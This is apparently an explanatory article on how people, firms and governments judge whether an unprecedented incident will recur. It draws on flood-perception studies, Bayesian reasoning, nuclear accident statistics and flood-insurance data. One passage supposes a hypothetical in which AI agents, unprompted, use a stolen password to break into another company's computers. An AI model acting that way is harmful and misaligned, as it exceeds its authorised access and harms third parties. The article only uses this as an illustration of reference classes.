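# How People and Organisations Respond to a First-of-Its-Kind Incident Judged Unlikely to Recur

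## What does it mean to treat a first-of-its-kind incident as a one-off?

A first-of-its-kind incident is a harmful event that observers assign to a class with no earlier cases. Examples include the first flood in a town with no record of flooding and the first accident in a new type of reactor. Afterwards, people have to decide whether it could happen again and whether to prepare for it. Some make a one-off judgement, meaning that they believe the incident is unlikely to recur, either because its causes were peculiar to it or because it was very improbable in the first place. Researchers have looked for this judgement among floodplain residents, organisations and governments, and they disagree about how common it is. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, where companies and governments are facing new kinds of incident.

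A flood in Tennessee in August 2021 is an example of an incident judged to be a one-off. In KAXE's *Climate expert on why people outside of Tennessee should be worried* (2021), a radio interviewer asked Janey Camp, a professor of civil and environmental engineering at Vanderbilt University, whether people in Tennessee now thought of such weather as normal. She did not think so. She said the flood was "more seen as an anomaly", although the state had had several significant floods in the previous decade and another in March of the same year. Camp was giving her impression of other people's views, not survey results. By her account, the flood was not the first of its kind, so residents could call it an anomaly only by disregarding the earlier floods.

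Academic study of such attitudes goes back at least to Burton and Kates (1963), in *The Perception of Natural Hazards in Resource Management*, and to Robert Kates's doctoral dissertation of the previous year. For the dissertation, Kates interviewed people in LaFollette, Tennessee, about their experience of floods. William Travis quotes from it in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates*, written after Kates's death in 2018. For some residents, Kates wrote, floods did "not exist at all". Others accepted that there had been floods but did not think of them as events that repeat. They believed that each one was a true act of God and that nobody could know anything about the next.

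According to Travis, Kates also found that engineers often stated guesses as fact. One engineering calculation put the 1,000-year flood on the local creek at about one and a half times the size that another source gave for the maximum probable flood. Engineers avoided the uncertainty by writing down a single number, much as residents did by denying the hazard.

Later writers turned observations like these into lists. *Perception of Hazards and Extreme Events*, a 1999 Lancaster University course text by Chris Park, describes five common reactions among people who live with a natural hazard. Some deny that the hazard exists. Others doubt that it will recur, reasoning that lightning never strikes the same place twice. Some leave the matter to a higher power, such as God, fate or the national government. Others see a regular cycle in irregular events, so if they think a river floods every five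 years, they expect five safe years after each flood. A few optimists convince themselves that the hazard is becoming rarer, despite evidence to the contrary.

Only people who doubt that the hazard will recur are judging it a one-off in the strict sense. Someone who believes in a five-year cycle expects another flood, just not soon, and someone who leaves flood protection to the government may expect one next spring. In the year after a flood, an outside observer would have trouble telling these people apart, because none of them has much reason to buy sandbags. Park gives no figures for how many people react in each way, so the list is not evidence that doubt about recurrence is the usual reaction.

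### Belief, preparation and persistence

The complaint that people "treat disasters as one-offs" conflates three things: whether people believe the incident will recur, whether they decide to prepare for another, and how long their preparation lasts. Preparation here means spending money, time or effort after an incident to prevent a similar one or limit its harm. Evidence about the belief, the decision or the duration is weak evidence about the other two.

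People can believe that an event will happen again without believing that it will harm them, and it is the expectation of harm that would move them to act. The Lancaster University text reports interviews about coastal storms that Kates held with residents of the east coast of the United States. Nine-tenths of them had experienced storms, but only two-thirds expected storms in the future, so a substantial minority, at least 23 in every 100, had been through a storm and did not expect another. Half of the residents had suffered some damage to their property, and a third expected damage in the future. If everyone who expected damage also expected a storm, then half of the people who expected a storm did not expect it to damage their property. Storms were a familiar hazard on that coast, so these numbers do not carry over directly to events of a new kind.

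Nor does a person who expects a repeat always prepare for it. Suppose that a shop floods for the first time, and that the owner now puts the chance of a flood at 10 per cent in any year. Over ten years that makes another flood more likely than not (about 65 per cent). Each flood would cost her $15,000. A barrier that keeps the water out for ten years costs $20,000. Without the barrier she can expect to lose

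10 × 0.10 × $15,000 = $15,000

over the ten years, which is less than the price of the barrier. She expects a repeat, and she declines to prepare, and she has made no mistake. Her neighbour thinks the flood was close to a fluke and puts the chance at 1 per cent a year, but he keeps $400,000 of stock on the ground floor. His expected loss is 10 × 0.01 × $400,000 = $40,000, so he buys the barrier. Here the person who comes nearer to a one-off judgement is the one who prepares.

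Real cases are harder to interpret because researchers often see the behaviour but not the belief behind it. Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, a short chapter on how people revise their view of a risk after an extreme event, give the example of earthquake insurance in California. Fewer than one household in five had it, although information about the risk was well known. They also cite a late-1970s study by Howard Kunreuther, which found that Californians in areas prone to floods and earthquakes often went without insurance even when it was subsidised. The chance of such a disaster was perhaps 1 in 100 or 1 in 50. Kousky and her co-authors interpret this as neglect of the risk, and for subsidised insurance that seems a fair reading. But some uninsured households may have believed in the risk and thought the policy a bad buy, or may not have had the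 money. The Californian figure does show that a population can have good information about a hazard and still mostly go without one obvious kind of preparation. A lack of preparation, in a household or a company, is therefore not enough to show that the people concerned think the danger has passed.

How long preparation lasts is another separate question, and the best example comes from LaFollette. Several business owners there told Kates's interviewers that they had stocked up on sandbags right after a flood. Over time they got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and by the time of the interviews they were no longer sure where the bags were. Kates called this process atrophy. The owners had taken the flood seriously enough to spend money, and an interviewer who came a month after the water went down would have concluded that the town had learned from experience. Atrophy need not involve any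 change of mind, since an owner who has lost track of the bags might still say, if asked, that the creek will flood again.

### What counts as the first of its kind

Whether an incident is the first of its kind depends on the reference class, the set of events an observer treats as similar when estimating how often something happens. Suppose a group of AI agents (programs in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps, with little supervision) uses a stolen password to break into another company's computers, although nobody told them to. An observer who classes this as an attack by AI systems acting on their own may find no earlier case, and so has no past frequency to use. A security manager who classes it as a break-in with a stolen password will find many. Both classifications are accurate, but the security manager's earlier cases involve human intruders, and how often humans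 break in may be a poor guide to what AI agents will do.

No rule settles which class of events an incident belongs to, and any event is unique if described in enough detail. People who would rather not prepare can therefore rule out precedents by adding details. A narrow class can also feed alarm, because an event without precedent suggests that nobody understands the danger or knows its limits. So "nothing like this has ever happened before" does not by itself favour either complacency or panic.

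The same event can be familiar to some people and new to others. In 1993 the Missouri and Mississippi rivers flooded St. Louis County. Kousky and colleagues classify the flood as a familiar kind of event in the 100-year floodplain, where sellers had to disclose the risk by law and many owners had to carry flood insurance. They classify it as new in the 500-year floodplain, which had not flooded recently and had no such rules. They also suggest that people have difficulty extrapolating between risks that differ in their details but are otherwise very similar, which they call "resembled risks". They say that evidence from terrorist incidents and financial markets supports this, but leave the subject to future research.

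Whether an incident is the first of its kind also depends on whether near misses count. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a river rising to the top of a levee that holds. If near misses belong to the reference class, many apparent firsts are the third or fourth in a series whose earlier cases ended without serious harm.

A count of incidents means little without the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Exposure is usually measured in reactor-years for nuclear power and in flights for aviation. For AI agents, the unit might be the run, meaning one agent working on one task. One serious incident in a thousand runs suggests a much higher risk than one in a billion. But the exposure is often unknown. Kousky and colleagues give as examples the number of people who have had contact with a particular chemical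 and the number of terrorist plots the authorities have stopped, which people without access to classified information cannot find out.

Whether an incident is likely to recur also depends on how many runs there are. If an agent does something seriously harmful once in every million runs, a manager who calls the incident a freak event is right about the next run. But if customers start ten million runs a year, the expected number of such incidents is ten a year, and it rises to a hundred if use grows tenfold and nothing else changes. People who argue about whether an incident was a one-off may therefore be using different units without noticing, with some judging the risk per run and others the risk per year.

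AI incidents can affect both developers, which train AI models, and deployers, which use AI systems in their own work or services. Some firms are both. A bank that answers its customers' questions with another company's model is a deployer. The developer may know of failures in its own tests and at several customers, while the bank knows only about its own. The bank's first incident might therefore be the developer's fifth, and treating it as a one-off could be reasonable for the bank but indefensible for the developer.

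### Four kinds of risk

Kousky and colleagues sort risks into four kinds, based on whether the event has happened before and whether anybody had thought of it.

| | Out of mind | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| **Has not occurred** | Virgin risk: a car crashing into one's living room; for society, the collapse of securities markets in 2008–09 | Contemplated risk: a heart attack, for somebody who has never had one; for the United States, an avian flu pandemic |
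| **Has occurred** | Neglected risk: an asteroid exploding over land | Experienced risk: the flu, a minor car accident, a computer crash |

The asteroid is the least familiar of these examples. In 1908, one exploded over Tunguska in Siberia with 1,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb and toppled 80 million trees. The public has since stopped thinking about the possibility of another such explosion, though a few specialists at NASA still do.

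People can disagree about how to classify some examples, usually because they disagree about which earlier events were of the same kind. Stock markets had crashed before 2008, most famously in 1929, so the collapse of 2008–09 is a virgin risk only for someone who considers it a different kind of event. The classification also depends on who must have "recognised" the risk. If safety researchers have warned about a certain kind of AI accident for years, it is a contemplated risk for them but a virgin risk for a customer who never read the warnings.

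First-of-its-kind incidents can come from either cell of the top row, virgin risks or contemplated risks. This is easy to overlook because the chapter's best-known conjecture, that people overestimate the chance of a repeat after a virgin risk occurs, does not cover contemplated risks. People who had a danger in mind beforehand might respond differently from people who were surprised by it. Risks also move between cells. A virgin risk that occurs becomes an experienced risk while people keep it in mind, and a neglected risk when they forget it.

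### Three rival descriptions

The research describes three ways people respond to a first-of-its-kind incident. In dismissal, they judge the incident a one-off and prepare little or not at all. In overreaction, they raise their estimate of the danger too far and spend more on it than it warrants. In reaction followed by decay, they take the incident seriously and prepare, but their concern or preparation then declines while the danger remains, as happened with the sandbags.

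These responses are harder to tell apart than they look because the evidence depends on when it is collected. Soon after an incident, people who are overreacting and people whose reaction will later fade give the same anxious answers and stockpile the same supplies. Ten years later, a town that dismissed its flood and a town that prepared and then forgot may both have no sandbags. Only repeated observations of the same people can separate these responses, and the observations have to cover both belief and preparation, since a government might spend heavily on a danger that most of its citizens regard as over. Identifying overreaction also requires some idea of how much a single event should have changed the estimate of the risk.

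## How much should one unprecedented incident change the estimate of another?

One incident can justify a very large change in the estimate of a risk, or almost no change, depending on what people had reason to believe beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It starts from a prior, the probability that somebody gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and leads to a posterior, the probability after seeing it. With two competing hypotheses the rule is short:

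odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence under one hypothesis ÷ chance of the evidence under the other)

If an accident is 50 times as probable under one hypothesis as under another, observing one multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 50.

People have no prior estimate of a virgin risk. Kousky and colleagues give the example of Carl Glatfelter Jr., a Pennsylvania man who was pushed out of a back window of his house when a car came through the front wall. They suggest that, if asked for a number beforehand, he might have put the risk at 1 in 100 million a year. Afterwards he would have to reconstruct that estimate, which people do badly, partly because they tend to remember their old estimates as higher than they were. He would also have to decide how firmly he would have held it. Kousky and her co-authors think this last step is almost beyond human ability, but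 it greatly affects the revised estimate.

### When the estimate itself is in doubt

Suppose the managers of an industrial plant are 99 per cent confident in a safety model in which a certain disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. They give the other 1 per cent to a rival model, in which the chance is 1 in 100 a year. The disaster happens within ten years.

The chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 0.0001 under the safety model and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.0956, under the rival. The probability of the rival model is now

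(0.01 × 0.0956) ÷ (0.01 × 0.0956 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

The managers' expected yearly rate is the average of the two models' rates, weighted by how probable each model is.

Before: 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011, or 0.011 per cent

After: 0.91 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 per cent

One disaster has raised the estimated rate about 80-fold. A manager who says that this was a 1-in-100,000 event, and so will not happen again for a very long time, is relying on the estimate that the disaster has just discredited. Ten years without a disaster would have changed the estimate far less, lowering the rival's probability only from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

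The result depends on the managers' prior confidence in the safety model and on the yearly rate in the rival model. If they had been 99.99 per cent confident in the safety model, the rival's probability would rise to only 9 per cent after the disaster, and the estimated yearly rate would be about 0.09 per cent. That is a tenth of the earlier answer, but still about 80 times their estimate the day before. If the rival's rate is instead 1 in 1,000 a year and the managers began 99 per cent confident in the safety model, they end up with even odds between the models and an estimated yearly rate of 0.05 per cent. A manager who gave the rival no chance at all would have to keep estimating the rate at 1 in 100,000 a year, however many disasters followed.

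Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the general argument. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

They suppose that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a flaw and that, if it does, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be by far the most likely explanation.

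A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 probably understates how often experts' arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. The share of flawed papers would be higher still, because not every flawed paper deserves retraction. They also consider the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the probability as easily as raise it. That is true for most estimates, but when the estimate is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher.

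In 1975 an American study known as WASH-1400 estimated the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core by tracing how equipment and operators might fail. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a later essay, recounts that the study predicted one such accident per 20,000 reactor-years, but the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came in 1979, after only about 500. If the prediction was right, the chance of an accident that early was about 2.5 per cent. The essay says the accident could have been a fluke, and notes that the study had not covered reactors of the Three Mile Island type. WASH-1400 also gave an upper bound of about 3 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, which implies about a 14 per cent chance of an accident within 500 reactor-years. Three Mile Island was therefore fairly strong evidence against the central estimate but only weak evidence against the upper bound.

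### When exposure is growing

Bayesian updating can also show how much growing use raises the chance of a repeat. Suppose a company's AI agents have completed a million runs with one serious incident, and customers will start eight million more next year. Assume each run carries the same small, unknown risk and runs do not affect each other.

A common way to describe uncertainty about such a rate is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a shape and an exposure. Updating it is easy: add the number of incidents to the shape and the number of runs to the exposure. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with little information, has a shape of 0.5 and an exposure of zero. After one incident in a million runs the shape is 1.5 and the exposure is one million. The chance of no incident in the next eight million runs is

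(1 million ÷ 9 million)^1.5 = (1/9)^1.5 = 1/27

The chance of a repeat is therefore about 96 per cent. Someone who took the rate to be exactly one in a million would expect eight more incidents and put the chance of none at about 1 in 3,000. The gamma calculation gives a lower chance of a repeat because it allows for the possibility that the true rate is much lower and the company was unlucky in its first million runs.

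If engineers find a fix that cuts the incident rate by 90 per cent, the next eight million runs carry as much risk as 800,000 did before. The chance of no repeat is then (1/1.8)^1.5, or about 41 per cent, so a repeat is still more likely than not, at about 59 per cent. To get the chance of a repeat below 5 per cent, the engineers would have to cut the rate by about 99.6 per cent.

The chance of a repeat under other assumptions is as follows.

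| Prior and reference class | No fix | Fix removes 90% | Fix removes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior favouring lower rates (shape 0) | 89% | 44% | 7% |
| Jeffreys prior (shape 0.5) | 96% | 59% | 11% |
| All rates equally likely (shape 1) | 99% | 69% | 14% |
| Jeffreys prior, plus 20 million incident-free runs of an older system | 38% | 5% | 0.6% |

The choice of reference class affects the estimate much more than the choice among the three vague priors, which makes a moderate difference. If the older system was really similar, its 20 million runs without such an incident are good evidence that the incident was bad luck. If the new agents have abilities or permissions that the old ones lacked, the old runs are weak evidence about them, and counting those runs makes the new agents seem safer than the evidence supports. Disagreements about whether the incident was a one-off are therefore often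 about whether the old runs are relevant.

The way an incident comes to people's attention can also make the estimate too high. In *Inferences from alarming events*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1982) consider an event that makes people first notice a problem, when records of earlier and smaller events may no longer exist. They derive ways to estimate the risk from just the size of the event and the exposure before it. They warn against treating the size of the event as the smallest size people would have noticed. Suppose that the agent incident cost $50 million. An analyst might record one incident of at least $50 million per million runs. But the company would also have noticed an incident costing $5 million, and perhaps only a third of incidents above $5 million reach $50 million. In that case the analyst has overstated the rate of $50 million incidents by a factor of three. Pratt and Zeckhauser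 say an error of that size can easily arise.

### Estimates from nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is the most useful real-world test of these methods because large accidents have been few, reactor operating time is well recorded, and people have long disputed what the accidents imply. After Chernobyl, S. Islam and K. Lindgren began an exchange in *Nature* in 1986 about how many more reactor accidents to expect, and other writers continued it into 1987. The question arose again in 2011, when three reactors at Fukushima melted down after an earthquake and tsunami.

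Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, discuss a calculation that an engineer and an economist published in a French newspaper two months after the disaster. The pair divided four reactor explosions (one at Chernobyl, three at Fukushima) by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by 30 years and by the number of reactors in France or Europe. This gave 0.49 for France and 1.22 for Europe, and they concluded that an accident in Europe was a certainty. But these figures are expected numbers of accidents. On the same assumptions, the probability of at least one accident is about 39 per cent for France and 70 per cent for Europe. Counting Fukushima as one event instead of three lowers these to about 22 and 46 per cent.

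Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted ten core meltdowns since 1955, including Fukushima, and asked how much Fukushima should have raised the estimated rate of meltdowns per reactor-year. They got very different answers from their four models.

| Model | Rate before Fukushima | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, accident record only | 0.00062 | 0.00067 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, with a prior from an official safety study | 0.00041 | 0.00044 | up 8% |
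| Rate that falls steadily over time | 0.0000097 | 0.000032 | 3.3 times |
| Changing rate, with recent years weighted most | 0.000044 | 0.00195 | 44 times |

In the constant-rate models, a tenth meltdown raises the estimated accident rate only a little. But those models assume that a reactor in 1960 was as likely to melt down as one in 2010. If a model allows for improving safety, the estimated rate before Fukushima is much lower, so the accident raises it more. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the model that gives the most weight to recent years, because their statistical test rejected the assumption that accidents in different years are independent. In their abstract, they oddly give the increase as a factor of ten. They argue that a large increase is realistic because the accident exposed weak regulation and neglected natural hazards that other plants may share.

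The 44-fold figure is hard to believe as a forecast. It implies 0.85 expected core meltdowns across the world's 433 reactors in the following year. A model that gives less weight to old accidents also gives less weight to old years without accidents, so one event can change its estimate too much. The published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014), compares the models under three definitions of an accident. The independence assumption failed once the definition included less serious accidents, and the model with a changing rate again gave the largest increase.

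Definitions matter this much because there have been so few large accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on how Fukushima is counted. Even safety analysts' most conservative estimate for light water reactors (those cooled with ordinary water), 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, would predict only about one. Broader definitions provide more data, but the data are less informative about the worst accidents. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* addresses this by treating severe accidents as minor incidents that got worse, so that the record of minor incidents helps to estimate the chance of a core melt. This approach assumes that severe accidents start in the same way as minor ones.

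Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents and measured each by its cost in dollars. They estimated that accidents costing at least $20 million happen at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. From the distribution of costs they calculated a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, one as costly as Chernobyl within 27, and one as costly as Fukushima within 50. They stressed that the uncertainty was "tremendous". In a later analysis of 216 events, they estimated that it would take 60 to 150 years to reach a 50 per cent chance of an accident as costly as Fukushima. The difference between the two estimates shows how loosely the data constrain the answer, but neither supports the view that Fukushima was the last accident of its kind.

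The main objection to all such estimates is that the industry changes after each accident, so no two accidents happen under the same conditions. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, argue that past frequencies are not objective probabilities, because reactors differ in design, location and regulation, and accidents lead to new safety standards. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same problem with every client that learns from its losses, and still find stable patterns. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concluded that the accident record rules out the industry's own very low estimates with very high confidence, under any reasonable assumption about how safety standards have varied over time and between regions. This conclusion is more secure than any particular estimate of the return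 period, because a record with far too few accidents to determine the true rate can still show that a proposed rate is much too low.

### When a one-off judgement is sound

The judgement that an incident is unlikely to recur is sound if people have removed the cause, if the exposure has ended, or if extensive experience shows that the rate is low.

Removing the cause of one incident may hardly reduce the risk of another, because the same harm can usually come about in many ways. Suppose that a plant has 1,000 possible chains of failure, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, so that the total chance of a disaster is about 1 per cent a year. After one chain causes a disaster, investigators can truthfully say that it was extraordinarily unlikely, and engineers can make it impossible, but the other 999 remain and the total risk is still about 1 per cent a year. An incident with peculiar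 causes is therefore poor evidence of a low risk. The Fukushima disaster took a magnitude 9 earthquake and a wave more than 10 metres high, but according to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, the plant's operator ignored evidence that emerged in the 1980s that such waves had struck the area before.

The nuclear record suggests that fixes can work and still leave the largest accidents possible. After Three Mile Island, operators introduced control-room simulators for individual plants and new emergency procedures. Wheatley and colleagues found that accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, and that the median cost of an accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. They acknowledge that the fall in the median may partly reflect better reporting of small accidents. Yet the most expensive accidents came to account for a larger share of the total cost, and Fukushima alone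 made up about 60 per cent of it.

The exposure ends if, for example, a company closes the only plant of a certain design. Announcing a better design does not end it. In a University of Sussex news article, Benjamin Sovacool points out that the risks of older reactors remain for as long as they run, whatever new technology the industry introduces.

If the agent incident had been the only one in ten billion runs, the chance of a repeat in the next eight million would be about 0.1 per cent, and a manager could reasonably treat it as a one-off when planning for next year. Kousky and colleagues agree that another event should change an estimate only slightly when people understand the system well and have plenty of data, but they add that people often overestimate how much data they have. Measuring the risk of a flood that comes about once a century, for example, would take thousands of years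 of records, even if the river never changed.

### When declining to prepare is reasonable

People who correctly judge that a repeat is possible may still be right not to prepare, like the shopkeeper for whom a flood barrier cost more than the damage it would prevent. Preparation is worthwhile when the reduction in the chance of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds its cost. The plant managers, for example, now put the chance of a disaster at 0.9 per cent a year. If they could halve that chance for $1 million a year and a disaster would cost $50 million, the expected saving would be about $225,000 a year, and they should decline even though their estimate has risen 80-fold. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the expected saving would be about $4.5 million a year, and they should pay.

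When the possible harm is very large, even a small probability can justify preparation. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, takes its title from this principle. To the objection that the probabilities are too rough to use, it responds that decision-makers have nothing better and that doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection is that anybody could block any activity by claiming it might cause a big enough catastrophe, so the source of the claim and the evidence behind it matter. An actual incident helps because it can give a previously only imaginable danger at least some track record.

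Bizet and Lévêque suggest a way to decide when the estimates conflict. Their best case for a new reactor, taken from the manufacturer's safety target, is a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a large release of radiation. Their worst case, based on past accidents, is 1 in 10,000. A decision-maker gives the worst case a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how cautious she wants to be, and gives the best case the rest. With their figures for damage, the expected cost of accidents is about €20,000 per reactor per year in the best case and €20 million in the worst. A measure that removed the whole risk for €1 million a year would be worth buying for anyone who gave the worst case a weight above about 0.05.

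## Do people prepare more or less after a disaster they had not expected?

Kousky and colleagues conjecture that people overestimate the chance of a repeat after a virgin risk occurs, but raise their estimate too little or not at all after an experienced risk occurs. To illustrate the first part, they imagine an event that nobody had considered and that ought to raise the estimate of a risk from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent. People might raise it to 5 per cent instead. They made these numbers up to explain the idea, and they called for more examples and laboratory tests. If they are right, people should seldom treat a first-of-its-kind event as a one-off, and complacency should be more common after the third flood than after the first.

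### House prices after the 1993 flood

*Learning from Extreme Events* (Kousky, 2010) compared house prices in St. Louis County, Missouri, before and after the 1993 flood, using data on all sales of single-family homes from 1979 to 2006. Prices fell by 2 to 5 per cent in the 500-year floodplain, where the chance of a flood each year is at least 0.2 per cent but below 1 per cent, whether or not the water had reached the house. Prices did not change significantly in the 100-year floodplain, where the yearly chance is at least 1 per cent, although many homes there had flooded. Across all the towns on the Missouri and Mississippi rivers, prices fell by 6 to 10 per cent compared with the interior of the county.

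The 500-year floodplain is a doubtful example of a virgin risk. Many owners there may never have thought about floods, but they lived near rivers whose recorded floods go back to the early 1800s, and some lived behind levees built to hold back floods. Water in their own street was probably the only new part. That is closer to a familiar hazard in an unfamiliar place than to a car crashing into a living room.

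It is also unclear whether buyers overreacted, because that depends on how much risk they assumed beforehand, which nobody measured. Suppose that a flood costs an owner 40 per cent of the house's value and that buyers discount future losses at 5 per cent a year. Each additional 0.1 percentage points of yearly flood risk then lowers the price by 0.8 per cent, so a fall of 2 to 5 per cent means that buyers added about 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to their estimate of the yearly risk. If they had previously assumed no risk, their new estimate was close to the figure on the flood map. If they had believed the map, their new estimate was roughly 0.45 to 0.8 per cent, which is not obviously too high after several levees had failed.

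The lack of price movement in the 100-year floodplain is more puzzling. The flood record was short, and the chapter gives two more reasons why prices there should have fallen: the risk was rising, and the 1993 flood was much more severe than earlier ones. A small change in beliefs about the risk should also have been easier to see there. In a footnote to an earlier draft, Kousky and colleagues suppose that flood risk had already taken 18 per cent off prices in the 100-year floodplain and 1 per cent off prices in the 500-year floodplain. Tripling the first discount would take another 36 per cent off the value of a house, while multiplying the second by five would take off only another 4 per cent.

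Prices may be a poor measure of belief, however. An average can hide movements in opposite directions. *Flood Risk Perception in the Housing Market* (Hennighausen and Suter, 2020) found that after a severe flood in Colorado, houses in the 100-year floodplain that had flooded lost value, while those that had escaped gained value relative to others. If the same thing happened in St. Louis County, buyers there did change their beliefs about flood risk, but the two effects cancelled out in the average. Prices also respond to the cost of insurance. *Climate Risk and Beliefs in New York Floodplains* (Gibson and Mullins, 2020) found that house prices fell after a law that raised flood insurance premiums, after Hurricane Sandy, and after the release of new flood maps. The fall in prices across whole river towns could also partly reflect damaged roads and lost businesses.

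Kousky and Kunreuther's *Improving Flood Insurance and Flood Risk Management* reviewed how St. Louis had coped with flood risk over the following 15 years. Despite the fall in prices, many property owners still did not buy flood insurance, and people still underestimated the risk.

### How long households stay insured

Insurance purchases are a more direct sign of preparation than house prices, because a household decides each year whether to pay for insurance. They also suit before-and-after comparisons in the United States. For decades the federal National Flood Insurance Program set the premiums and did not raise them for households that had flooded, so a rise in sales after a flood was not a response to a change in price.

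Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, counted flood insurance policies per person in communities across the country from 1990 to 2007, and compared the counts before and after 643 floods that the president had declared disasters. The rate showed no trend in the years before a flood. It rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood, peaked the next year at 9 per cent above its earlier level, and then declined steadily. After nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

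The rise was small in absolute terms. In a town where 10 homes in 100 had insurance, a 9 per cent increase would add less than one insured home per 100. Most people who were uninsured before the flood remained so.

When a second flood hit the same community, the same rise and decline followed. This counts against the second half of the conjecture, which predicts a weak response when people already know the hazard. Sales also rose, by about a third as much, in places that had not flooded but shared a local television market with places that had. This increase was no larger in places that were closer to the flood or had a similar flood history. Homeowners seem to have responded more to seeing a flood on the news than to what it implied about their own homes.

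A decline in sales is not by itself evidence of a mistake, because a person who applies Bayes' rule correctly will also lower the estimate with each dry year. Gallagher therefore tested whether the rise and decline had the right size and speed. In his full-information model, a homeowner remembers every flood and gives each the same weight:

estimated yearly chance = (floods + α) ÷ (years + α + β)

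The constants α and β represent what the homeowner believed before looking at the record. In the alternative model, observations lose weight as they age. A flood or a dry year counts fully when it happens, δ times as much a year later, δ² times as much after two years, and so on, with δ below 1.

For example, a homeowner who gives every year equal weight knows of 5 floods in her county in the past 50 years. If we ignore initial beliefs, she estimates a 10 per cent chance of a flood in any year. Another flood the next year raises her estimate to 6 in 51, or 11.8 per cent, and it takes nine dry years to return to 10 per cent. Her neighbour also starts at 10 per cent, but he gives older years less weight (δ = 0.9), so his whole past record counts for only about ten years. The same flood raises his estimate to 19 per cent, and it falls back to about 10 per cent after six dry years.

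Gallagher simulated both models with county flood records going back to 1958. The full-information model could not reproduce both the size of the jump in insurance and the speed of the decline. Whenever a model fitted the data acceptably, homeowners in the best version discounted older floods.

A community can discount past floods even if nobody has forgotten them, because newcomers may know nothing of floods before their time. About 5.5 per cent of a typical county's residents had arrived within the past year. Gallagher simulated homeowners who considered only the years they had lived in the county, and in many cases he reproduced the pattern without any forgetting. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Insurance declined faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with more newcomers did not have the larger jumps that would be expected if the explanation were right.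 Discounting is also reasonable if the river has changed. Gallagher assumed that each community's flood risk stayed constant for 50 years, which conflicts with what Kousky and her co-authors say about the St. Louis area.

Records of individual policies make it a little easier to tell people who dropped their insurance from people who moved. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) followed every new federal flood policy from 2001 to 2009 and found that half lapsed within two to four years. American households stayed in one home for a median of five to six years, so moving explains only some of the lapses.

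| Year of purchase | New policies | Still in force after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 841,000 | 73% | 39% | 29% |
| 2004 | 986,000 | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| 2005 | 849,000 | 76% | 53% | – |
| 2006 | 1,299,000 | 73% | 48% | – |

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, led many more people to buy policies, but they were no more likely than earlier buyers to keep them. The total number of policies grew by 14.3 per cent in 2006, against at most 4 per cent in other years. By 2009 more than half of the 2006 buyers had dropped out, a slightly higher share than among people who had bought in 2004 or 2005.

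People who made a small claim in their first year kept their flood insurance longer than people who made no claim, while those who made a very large claim dropped it sooner. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that some of the worst-hit owners moved away and that others thought another flood was now unlikely for years. Only the second group would be treating the flood as unlikely to recur, and the records cannot show how large that group was.

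### Why insurance rises and falls

Some households bought insurance after a flood because they had to. Kousky (2016), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, pointed out that people who receive federal disaster aid must maintain flood insurance. If the requirement lasts three years and many people then cancel, the number of policies will rise and fall even if nobody's beliefs have changed. The requirement could explain much of the rise where the flood struck, but not the smaller rise Gallagher found in places where people saw the flood only on television.

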